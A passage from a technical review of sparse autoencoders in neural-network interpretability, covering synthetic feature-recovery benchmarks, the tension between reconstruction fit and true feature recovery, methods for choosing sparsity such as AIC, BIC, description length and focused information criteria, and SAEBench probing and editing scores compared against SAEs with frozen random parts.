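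### Features with families and correlations

Treating features as independent is a simplification, because words, topics and grammatical forms occur together and some concepts imply others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built these relations into SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as every golden retriever is a dog. Two children of the same parent can't be active together, just as no animal is both a dog and a bird. A random pattern of weaker correlations connects features across the trees, and some features are far more common than others.

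The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs for language models to have too few latents as well. Even a perfect SAE would have no latent for three quarters of the features.

They use two main measures of recovery. For direction match, an algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

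direction match = average of |cos(latent direction, feature direction)|

(They call it the mean correlation coefficient.) A score of 1 means that every latent points exactly along a different true feature.

Firing accuracy treats each latent as a detector for the feature nearest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really active. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

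F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent fires on 100 inputs, and the feature is active on 80 of these and on 160 inputs overall. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. Firing accuracy is the average F1 over all latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction match and firing accuracy but explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, described below, explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery. Someone choosing by fit would therefore have picked one of the worst dictionaries over the best one.

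Nested training probably produces the Matryoshka result by discouraging feature absorption, in which a general "dog" latent fails to activate on golden retrievers. The full dictionary fits less well because training no longer optimizes its reconstruction alone.

The advantage doesn't always hold. At the lowest L0 values, many Matryoshka latents rarely fired, and recovery was worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of active features vary a lot, the old L1 SAEs had the best direction match, and they couldn't explain why. But the contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit remained when they used deeper family trees or made all features rarer.

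Even the best SAE was mediocre at detecting when features fired, with an accuracy of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't fully extract.

Fit and recovery also diverged when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations between features. Variance explained rose for every SAE type except Matryoshka, while firing accuracy fell slightly. If two features often occur together, a single active latent that points between them can stand in for both. This improves reconstruction, but the latent detects each feature poorly.

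### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It chooses its latents one at a time, and each choice depends on what the earlier ones left over:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder r.
2. Find the latent whose direction w has the largest dot product with r.
3. Add that dot product to the latent's activation and subtract the same multiple of w from r.
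4. Repeat until there have been k steps.

If the directions have length 1, each step lowers the squared error by (w·r)², so a step never makes the fit worse, even when the chosen latent's feature is absent from the input.

Suppose that an activation consists of two features at right angles, A and M, each with a coefficient of 5. The SAE has a latent for A but none for M. It also has a latent for an unrelated feature B, whose direction is at right angles to A and has a dot product of 0.3 with M. The first step selects the latent for A and subtracts 5A, which leaves 5M and a squared error of 25. The dot product of B with this remainder is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If no other latent has a larger dot product, the second step activates B at 1.5, and the squared error falls to 25 − 2.25 = 22.75.

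Feature B isn't in the input, so this is a false alarm. But the reconstruction is a little closer to the original, and the next step can select another latent that happens to overlap with the new remainder. With 4,096 latents, there is nearly always one. Over time, training may also turn B's direction towards the missing features it substitutes for, because this lowers the error further. That would make the direction match worse too.

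An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once from the original activation. It can also produce false positives, but it can't fit each latent to the residual left by the previous ones.

If this explanation is right, Matching Pursuit should explain more variance when features overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions creating more overlap and L0 fixed at 25. (The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of a random remainder in one step in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536.) For the other SAEs, more overlap reduced variance explained, as expected when features interfere with each other. For Matching Pursuit, it increased variance explained but reduced direction match and firing accuracy.

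Researchers have often criticised the single-step encoder because, in theory, a more flexible one could find the active features more accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that its simplicity is partly an advantage, because a more flexible encoder can fit overlaps instead of features.

### Right direction, wrong firing

The two measures of recovery don't always agree either. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data for his audit of benchmarks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that direction match and firing accuracy peaked at different L0 values in these tests. Part of the reason may be that a higher L0 makes latents fire more often, so they miss fewer occurrences of their features but also fire more often when those features are absent.

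In the extreme case, a latent points exactly along a feature and never fires when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such latents in a very small network. The network squeezes 32 features into eight dimensions and, because some matter more to its training loss than others, ends up representing 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on these activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. For TopK SAEs, fit and recovery moved in opposite directions:

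| Active latents (k) | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

This comparison is lopsided because a limit of 9 or 13 latents hardly restricts the SAE. Eight independent directions can rebuild any vector in eight dimensions. The comparison still shows that an SAE can have low error but be far from recovering the known features when L0 is much too high.

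Bal then treated the k = 4 SAE as good and the k = 13 SAE as degraded. For each of the 22 features, he presented inputs that contained only that feature and checked whether the best-matching latent fired. If the latent never fired, setting it to zero could not have any effect, so he called it causally inert.

Bal reports that up to 77% of the recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE, compared with 9% in the good one. However, that 77% is 17 of the 22 nearest latents, and only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90, so most of them were not recoveries. When Bal repeated the experiment under stricter numerical controls, 18 of the 22 features (82%) in the degraded SAE met the recovery threshold, and 3 of those 18 (17%) were inert, compared with 2 of 22 in the good SAE. The rise in recovery from 11% to 82% at the same k also shows how much these numbers depend on the training run.

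The inert latents in the good SAE still had cosines above 0.999. The small network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single latent for each pair. A latent's activation can't be negative, so it fires for only one feature of the pair, although its direction matches both if the sign is ignored. For one such pair, the latent fired on every input with the first feature and on none with the second.

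The result therefore depends partly on the matching rule. Korznikov and colleagues take the sign into account, so they would not have counted the second feature as recovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ignore the sign, but they pair each latent with only one feature, so one latent could not have counted as recovering both.

An inert latent can still be useful for some purposes. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the output for the second feature rose, and the other outputs changed about 300 times less on average. A researcher could use the latent to add the feature but not to detect it, and couldn't tell this from the fit or the cosine.

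Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, with 83 concepts he defined by example sentences. Only seven had a matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those latents was inert. Seven is too few to estimate a rate.

### What if real features aren't linear?

All these experiments assume that a feature is a fixed direction and that activations are sums of such directions. Real models may not always work this way. Shi and colleagues cite a language model that uses a curve to represent a character count. An SAE can only approximate this curve, using several latents. Critics can therefore object that failures on synthetic data may be weak evidence about language models.

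Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that linear features are the best case for an SAE, since researchers designed SAEs for them. They call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, because a type of SAE that fails when features are linear by construction has little chance of working when they are only roughly linear. The results also weaken a common defence of SAEs, which blames their failures on nonlinear features, since SAEs do poorly here even though all the features are linear.

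This answers the objection about linearity, but synthetic data can be unrealistic in other ways, some of which, such as greater overlap between feature directions, make the task harder than it is in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would overlap with their nearest neighbours by less than 0.1 on average. The figure is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and about 0.35 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But real models also have far more dimensions, which should make recovery easier, so the paper's 7–9% is not an estimate, or even an upper limit, for language models.

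The 7–9% that Korznikov and colleagues report also can't be compared directly with the results from SynthSAEBench. It is the share of features above a threshold, while the direction match in Chanin's tests is an average cosine, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 according to Shi and colleagues. The data differ as well.

The comparison between types of SAE has better support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Matryoshka SAEs also do well on benchmarks for real language models despite their poorer fit, while Matching Pursuit SAEs do badly despite their excellent fit. Nobody designed the synthetic data to produce this ranking, so the agreement is some evidence that the data resemble real activations in the ways that matter here.

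Models trained on board games offer another check. Their activations come from ordinary training, so nobody has built in linear features, but researchers know the true state of the board. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which the best SAEs for a chess model recovered the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear classifiers trained with the board state as labels. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised network scored only 0.01, so the 0.85 reflects something the chess model had learned. In the same study, SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered board properties better than SAEs with 4,096, even though the usual scores, which don't use the board state, did not distinguish between the two sizes.

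## Choosing how many latents: sparsity levels and information criteria

Korznikov and colleagues could give their SAEs the right size and the right L0 because they had built the data themselves, but nobody knows the right values for a language model. Researchers usually train SAEs at several L0 values, plot reconstruction error against L0, and accept any reasonably sparse point on the curve. Statisticians make such choices more formally, using scores such as AIC, BIC and description length.

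### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 can reduce its error by learning the wrong latents. A small example adapted from the paper's proof shows how.

Suppose two features have directions at right angles and always have strength 1 when active. The first occurs alone on 20% of inputs, the second alone on another 20%, and both on 40%. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If each latent points along a different feature, the SAE reconstructs the single-feature inputs exactly but loses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

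If the first latent instead points halfway between the two features, it exactly reconstructs inputs that contain both, but it loses half the squared length of the first feature when that feature occurs alone. The average error is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, a quarter of the error with the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local optimum when L0 is too low. A small change towards a mixture of features always lowers the error, so training moves away from the true features even if it starts there. They confirmed this with five features in 20 dimensions, with two features active on average. One shared feature tended to occur with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. At 1.8, training mixed some of the shared feature into the other four latents, even though the SAE started at the correct solution.

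When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of the shared feature. With no correlation, the latents didn't mix features. Negative correlation may matter more in practice, because most topics in a language rarely occur together. One example they give is a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "minus Harry Potter".

In a larger test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at a time. They trained an SAE at an L0 of 5 and compared it with one they built by hand from the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on the usual plot of error against L0.

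The comparison puts the correct dictionary at a disadvantage because it allows only 5 latents per input, while that dictionary needs about 11. At an L0 of 11, training found the true features, so good fit and correct latents went together. But a researcher with a real model can't tell whether their L0 is too low or too high.

Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but less of it. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 during training learned the right features, but one that started at 2 and was raised to 11 kept many of its wrong ones.

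### Looking for the right L0 without the error

Latents that have absorbed pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose to measure how much the latents of a dictionary overlap:

c_dec = average of |cos(direction i, direction j)| over all pairs of latents

The researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the one with the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed at roughly 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap by putting them in 40 dimensions.

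Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0 but almost flat over a long range of higher values. In both models, c_dec began to rise sharply as L0 fell just below about 200, and small classifiers trained on a few latents also did best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

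They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, and as one signal among several. c_dec alone also can't show that a dictionary is correct. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, have an average overlap of only about 0.017, so a dictionary of random directions would score well without matching any feature. The measure is only informative for comparing SAEs trained in the same way at different L0 values.

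There may also be no single correct L0. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Some mixing remained even at that L0. On SynthSAEBench, direction match and firing accuracy peaked at different L0 values. On Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

### AIC, BIC and description length

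The formal methods give each candidate a score, and the lowest score wins. The two best known are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A better fit makes −2 ln L smaller, while more parameters make the first term, the penalty, larger. BIC's penalty is larger than AIC's once n is 8 or more.

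AIC estimates how well a model would fit new data from the same source. If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as the amount of data grows. A researcher who wants to know which features a model uses would therefore seem to need BIC.

Description length aims at compression. It is the number of bits needed to write down the data exactly with the help of the model. An event with probability P takes −log₂ P bits in an ideal code, so common patterns are cheap. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, applied this to learned dictionaries for images, long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. They add up three costs:

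total length = L(dictionary) + L(activations) + L(residuals)

For each input, they use log₂ p bits to state γ, the number of the p directions that are active, and log₂ C(p, γ) bits to state which ones, where C(p, γ) is the number of ways to choose γ directions from p. The sign and size of each activation take more bits. They also delete any direction that makes the average description longer. On a collection of photographs, this left 250 directions and a description length of about 4.1 bits per pixel, compared with 8 bits for a raw pixel.

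Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, point out that the probability models used to compute description length are tools and are not assumed to describe how the data arose.

### One more latent

AIC and BIC rest on assumptions that suit a regression with a dozen variables better than they suit an SAE. For example, in an SAE on activations with 2,304 entries, each additional latent adds 2,304 encoder weights, 2,304 decoder weights and one encoder bias, or 4,609 parameters. With a million tokens, ln n is 13.8, so BIC's penalty rises by 4,609 × 13.8, or about 63,700, per latent.

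To compute the likelihood, assume that all residual entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance s². Then, with d entries per token,

−2 ln L = n · d · ln s² + constant

Here n · d is about 2.3 billion. The new latent lowers BIC if it reduces ln s² by more than 63,700 / 2.3 billion, a cut of about 0.003% in residual variance. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand and removes 3% of the error on those tokens would barely meet this threshold.

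The width hardly matters, because it appears in both the penalty and the likelihood and nearly cancels. The threshold is about 2 ln n / n, so it shrinks quickly with more data. These small thresholds still add up over a whole dictionary:

| Tokens | BIC: cut needed for one more latent | BIC: cut needed to go from 16,384 to 32,768 latents | AIC: same doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.003% | 36% | 6% |
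| 500 million | 0.000008% | 0.13% | 0.013% |

BIC's penalty strongly discourages doubling the dictionary when there are a million tokens, but it has almost no effect with 500 million, the number Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for their main SAEs. Choosing by BIC is then nearly the same as choosing by reconstruction error.

These figures depend on whether activations count as parameters. The example doesn't count them, because the encoder computes them from the input. Classical dictionary learning has no encoder, so each input's activations must be fitted as parameters, and k grows with the data. If the new latent's activation on each of the million tokens counted as a parameter, the required cut would be about 0.6% instead of 0.003%. A randomly chosen direction would remove 1/2,304, or 0.04%, of an evenly spread residual if its activation could be set freely on every token. Adding that direction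 would lower BIC if the activations weren't counted, but raise it if they were.

Tokens aren't independent either, since neighbouring words come from the same sentence. If a million tokens carried only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the threshold for one latent would rise to about 0.18%. BIC's derivation also assumes a single best setting of the parameters, around which the fit worsens in every direction. SAEs often have families of equally good settings, such as the cancelling pairs that can rebuild PC1, so the number of parameters isn't a proper measure of their complexity.

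Counting parameters more accurately would not solve the problem in *Sparse but Wrong*. The trained SAE and the correct one have the same number of parameters, and neither AIC nor BIC includes L0, so the two SAEs receive equal penalties. Both criteria therefore favour the trained SAE, which has the wrong dictionary but the lower error.

Both penalties are meant to exclude parameters that fit noise, and in the example BIC does this well. In theory, a parameter that fits only noise lowers −2 ln L by about 1, so a latent that fits only noise would lower it by roughly 4,600, far less than its BIC penalty of 63,700. But a latent that mixes two correlated features fits a real pattern. The features will also occur together in the next million tokens, and more data makes the reduction in error more certain.

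### Description length for SAEs

Description length does penalize L0. With Ramírez and Sapiro's code, specifying which 200 of 32,768 latents are active takes about 1,750 bits per token. Description length also rules out the infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent that Gao and colleagues warned about, because identifying one latent among infinitely many would take infinitely many bits.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the idea of minimising description length to SAEs. They argue that optimising only for reconstruction and sparsity leads to extremely wide and sparse dictionaries. They trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and looked for the shortest description. A dictionary of whole memorised digits needs few latents per image but is huge, while a dictionary of tiny fragments needs many latents per image. The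 shortest description used line segments of a significant length, which a person might also pick as the parts of a digit. Nobody has a list of true features for MNIST, so this result shows that the selected parts look sensible, but not whether they are correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it requires candidates to reconstruct about equally well, and SAEs with different L0 values don't. The full sum above avoids this objection by including the residuals. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy data suggest which L0 it would select.

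At an L0 of 5, both dictionaries are the same size and their activations take about the same number of bits, so the difference in description length comes from the residuals. If these are Gaussian and evenly spread over the 100 dimensions, the wrong dictionary's description is shorter by 50 × log₂(4.88/2.73), or about 42 bits per input. Description length therefore favours the wrong dictionary too at this L0. If L0 can vary, the correct dictionary at 11 takes about 14 more bits to identify its active latents, plus the bits for six more activations, but it leaves almost no residual. Its description should then be shorter if the data have to be recorded at all precisely.

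The outcome is less clear for a language model, where no L0 brings the residual close to zero. The description length of an activation depends on how many digits are recorded. Pixels come in 256 levels, which sets the precision for images, but a language model's activations have no such natural unit. Recording more digits increases the description length of each active latent and may change which L0 is selected.

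### Where BIC finds the right structure

BIC can still work well in other settings. In one set of simulations, it could recover the true network structure, which held-out error, the usual score in machine learning, almost never did. In *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, McInerney and Burke (2024) generated data from a small network with three inputs, three hidden units and 16 parameters. They added ten irrelevant inputs and some noise, then searched for the network's structure, starting from all 13 inputs and ten hidden units. They ran the search 1,000 times at each sample size.

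| Observations | True structure found, BIC | True structure found, held-out error | Test error, BIC | Test error, held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43% | 1% | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| 500 | 85% | 0% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

With 1,000 observations, the two methods selected networks that predicted new data almost equally well, although one method found the true structure nearly every time and the other never did. Irrelevant inputs do little harm to predictions, so a search guided by held-out error tends to keep some of them. Selection by AIC never found the true structure and typically kept more than 140 parameters.

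The earlier arithmetic shows why BIC works here. Adding an input to the true network adds three weights, one for each hidden unit. With 1,000 observations, the input has to cut the residual variance by about 2% to improve the BIC, while an irrelevant input would cut it by about 0.3% by chance. Noise is the main source of error, and the true network is among the candidates. Neither condition holds for an SAE trained on hundreds of millions of tokens from a model with more features than the SAE has latents.

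The second condition may matter less than the first. McInerney and Burke also generated data from a formula that was not a network, with five relevant inputs and five irrelevant ones. The BIC search still picked exactly the relevant inputs in 2% of runs with 250 observations, 50% with 500 and 93% with 1,000.

Sometimes the number of parts doesn't matter. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much one variable reveals about another, such as how much a network's latent variable reveals about a physical quantity. The method fits the joint distribution of the two variables with a sum of Gaussians and computes the mutual information from the fit. In one test, AIC, BIC and held-out likelihood selected different numbers of Gaussians, but the three resulting estimates agreed within their uncertainties. Mutual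 information depends only on the total distribution, and different sets of Gaussians can add up to nearly the same total. Similarly, a linear readout from an SAE's full reconstruction depends only on the total, whereas the meaning of a single latent depends on how the SAE has divided up that total.

### Selecting for one quantity

AIC, BIC and description length each give a single ranking of the candidates, regardless of how the researcher will use the chosen model. The focused information criterion (FIC), which Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort introduced in 2003, gives a separate ranking for each quantity of interest, called the focus. The researcher names the focus, then picks the model that should estimate it with the smallest error. In their review of the method, *Focused Information Criteria*, Claeskens and Hjort (2026) write that "one model cannot be best for estimation of everything".

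The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

A small model usually has more bias because it leaves things out. A large one usually has more variance because it has more to estimate from the same data. Variance can be estimated by standard methods, but bias is harder, because nobody knows the true value of the focus. FIC gets around this with a wide model, one large enough that its own bias should be negligible:

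1. Estimate the focus with the candidate model and with the wide model.
2. Take the difference as an estimate of the candidate's bias, and square it.
3. Subtract the variance of that difference, since two noisy estimates would differ even if neither had any bias. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Add the variance of the candidate's estimate.

Suppose the wide model gives 10 with a variance of 4, a smaller model gives 11 with a variance of 1, and the difference between them has a variance of 3. The squared difference is 1, which is less than 3, so the estimated squared bias is zero. The smaller model scores 1 and the wide model scores 4, so the smaller one wins. If the smaller model had given 14, its score would have been 16 − 3 + 1 = 14, and the wide model would have won. (The wide model's score is just its variance, as in the formulas of *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria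 for Complex Data* (2026).)

Claeskens and Hjort illustrate the method with 691 people with diabetes and 32 models of their risk of serious eye disease. AIC selected a single model for everyone, with pulse rate and urine protein as the optional variables. They applied FIC to four kinds of male patient with high body-mass index and pulse rate. For two kinds, FIC selected the same model as AIC. For men with neither swelling of the retina nor protein in the urine, it selected a model with body-mass index instead, and for men with only the swelling, a model with a measure of blood sugar.

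AIC is close to a special case of FIC. One version of FIC handles several quantities at once by averaging their errors, with weights the researcher chooses. In linear regression, this version agrees with AIC in large samples if the prediction for every data point gets equal weight. Variance explained is a similar weighted average.

The idea carries over easily to some uses of SAEs. If the focus is a linear readout, the original activations give its exact value, so they can serve as the wide model, and a researcher can measure each SAE's error on the readout directly. In the two-number example, this would select decomposition B for a readout of b. FIC's variance term would also penalize a quantity that changes between training runs, and variance explained doesn't measure that change.

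The original formula would be much harder to apply to the SAE itself. It needs the wide model's Fisher information matrix, which describes how precisely the data determine each parameter and has one row and one column per parameter. For an SAE with 32,768 latents at width 2,304, the matrix would have about 151 million rows and 151 million columns. A researcher would have to estimate the variance another way, such as by training the SAE several times on different samples of text.

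FIC also requires a focus that means the same thing in every candidate model. Examples include the probability that a patient has eye disease, the value of a fixed readout, and the model's preference for "is" over "are" after a specified change to its activations. The importance of latent 512 does not qualify, because another SAE may have no corresponding latent.

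## Probing and editing real models: benchmark scores against fit

The accuracy with which a single latent can detect French text means the same thing in every SAE, unlike the importance of latent 512. Researchers have built benchmarks from such quantities. With SAEBench, the standard suite, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. One is a fit score, based on how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. The others test what a researcher can do with the latents.

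### What the tests measure

Sparse probing, the readout test, uses a small classifier to detect a concept from a few selected latents. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. If the classifier does well with only one latent, that latent can serve as a proxy for the concept.

RAVEL is the editing test that tries to make a model place Paris in Japan. A training procedure learns which latent values to copy. The RAVEL score is the average of one score for changing the intended attribute and another for leaving other attributes unchanged. An edit that changed nothing would get about 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5.

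Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether a researcher can delete an unwanted cue. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise professions from data in which all the doctors are male and all the nurses are female. It will rely partly on gender. The benchmark sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and checks how much the classifier improves on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

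If the accuracy is 60% before removal, 75% after it and 90% with unbiased training, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier per class, such as one for each of four professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, then subtracts the other classifiers' average accuracy loss from that classifier's loss. If the "doctor" classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

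In the labelling test, a judge model predicts when a latent fires from a description of that latent. The other two measures are feature absorption and unlearning. The unlearning measure tests whether suppressing some latents removes a model's knowledge of biology without harming its other knowledge.

### Where better fit brought better scores

Fit and usefulness often improved together in SAEBench. The old L1 SAEs had the worst fit and also the worst scores on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, both fit and labelling scores generally improved.

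Larger dictionaries also worsened absorption for almost every type of SAE and lowered SCR for most types. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception, as their absorption rose only slightly and their SCR generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that features split in the other types, so that removing a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept. However, SCR still fell when they allowed more latents to be removed.

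Matryoshka SAEs also show the clearest conflict between fit and usefulness. At L0 between 40 and 200, they fitted less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Above an L0 of 200, they often lost this advantage. Their lead on SCR also disappeared in the much smaller model Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents professions and demographic traits only weakly.

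Whitening the activations, as Delisle and Tan did with Qwen, has a similar effect. Saraswatula and Klindt reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on whitened activations were less faithful to the original but better at sparse probing. This is probably because whitening gives low-variance directions more weight in the loss, and some concepts lie along them.

The best L0 also depended on the task. A higher L0 improved fit and the RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption, while a lower L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes highest at intermediate values. At L0 values above 200, the poorly fitting L1 SAEs had the best one-latent probing scores of all.

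### SAEs with random parts

These comparisons treat the task scores as the better guide to quality. Korznikov and colleagues tested this assumption by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. If a benchmark measures whether an SAE has learned the model's features, these SAEs should score much lower on it than ordinary ones.

They tried three versions. With the frozen decoder, the random directions never change, and training changes only the encoder, which learns when to use them. With the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With the frozen encoder, the random weights that compute each latent's activation stay fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

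These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen SAEs match trained ones. Their headline figures are 0.79 against 0.85 for variance explained, 0.87 against 0.90 for labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures come from different frozen SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder supplies the 0.79 and the 0.73, but its probing score is only 0.66. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder, which explains just 57% of the variance. (Its random directions also aren't entirely uninformed,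 since Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.)

Of the scores, fit most reliably separated trained SAEs from frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across two types of SAE and three layers, with three seeds each. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, but was significantly better at probing in only 21 and at editing in 20. Against the soft-frozen decoder alone, it was significantly better at probing in two of six comparisons and at editing in none. With only three seeds, though, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

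Small gaps can also mislead when the worst realistic score is well above zero. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues got a probing accuracy of 0.65 from raw entries of the activation vector. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.659 is barely higher, and the frozen encoder's 0.638 is lower. The two studies trained different SAEs, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that these two frozen SAEs offered little beyond the raw activations. The editing scores on the other two layers are even less informative, because every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which is about what an edit that changed nothing would score.

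### Why random directions can pass

The probing and labelling tests don't use the decoder directions. They depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is fully trained in both frozen-decoder versions. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a published SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. Probing accuracy with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the labelling score stayed at 0.790. The editing score, which does depend on the directions, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

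The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer test for probing and labelling, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had a labelling score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. In Chanin's tests, an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold set to give the usual L0 scored clearly below the original on probing, labelling and editing. It still reached 0.744 on five-latent probing, which someone who didn't know the baseline might take for a decent result.

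The soft-frozen decoder's editing score is harder to dismiss, because editing depends on the directions. One reply is that training can still change a direction a lot while keeping its cosine with the starting point at 0.8. A unit vector with that cosine can have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to the starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting points, which rules out a close match but still allows a partial one.

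They also tried tighter limits:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest component free to learn | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73.4% | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69.1% | 0.637 | 0.681 |

At 0.95, at most a tenth of each direction's squared length can come from training, yet the editing score is only 0.04 below that of the fully trained SAE. So a good editing score isn't strong evidence that individual latents match features. This may be partly because RAVEL learns which latents to copy and can combine many of them, so no single latent has to represent "country" by itself.

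An SAE can also fit well before its directions have moved far from their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary JumpReLU SAE that explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, when most of its directions had moved little. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail. The strongest support for this narrower claim comes from editing with the soft-frozen decoder. The probing and labelling results mainly show that these tests can't assess the decoder.

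### Baselines for variance explained

Variance explained also needs a baseline, and clustering is a simple one. It sorts the activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average, like a dictionary in which exactly one latent is active at a time.

In the two-number example, a has a variance of 99 and b has a variance of 1. Suppose both are random draws from bell curves, so there are no concepts to find. Sixteen well-placed clusters along a would still capture about 99% of its variance, or 98% of the total. Decomposition B explained only 95.05% of the total, although it reproduced b perfectly and captured 95% of a's variance.

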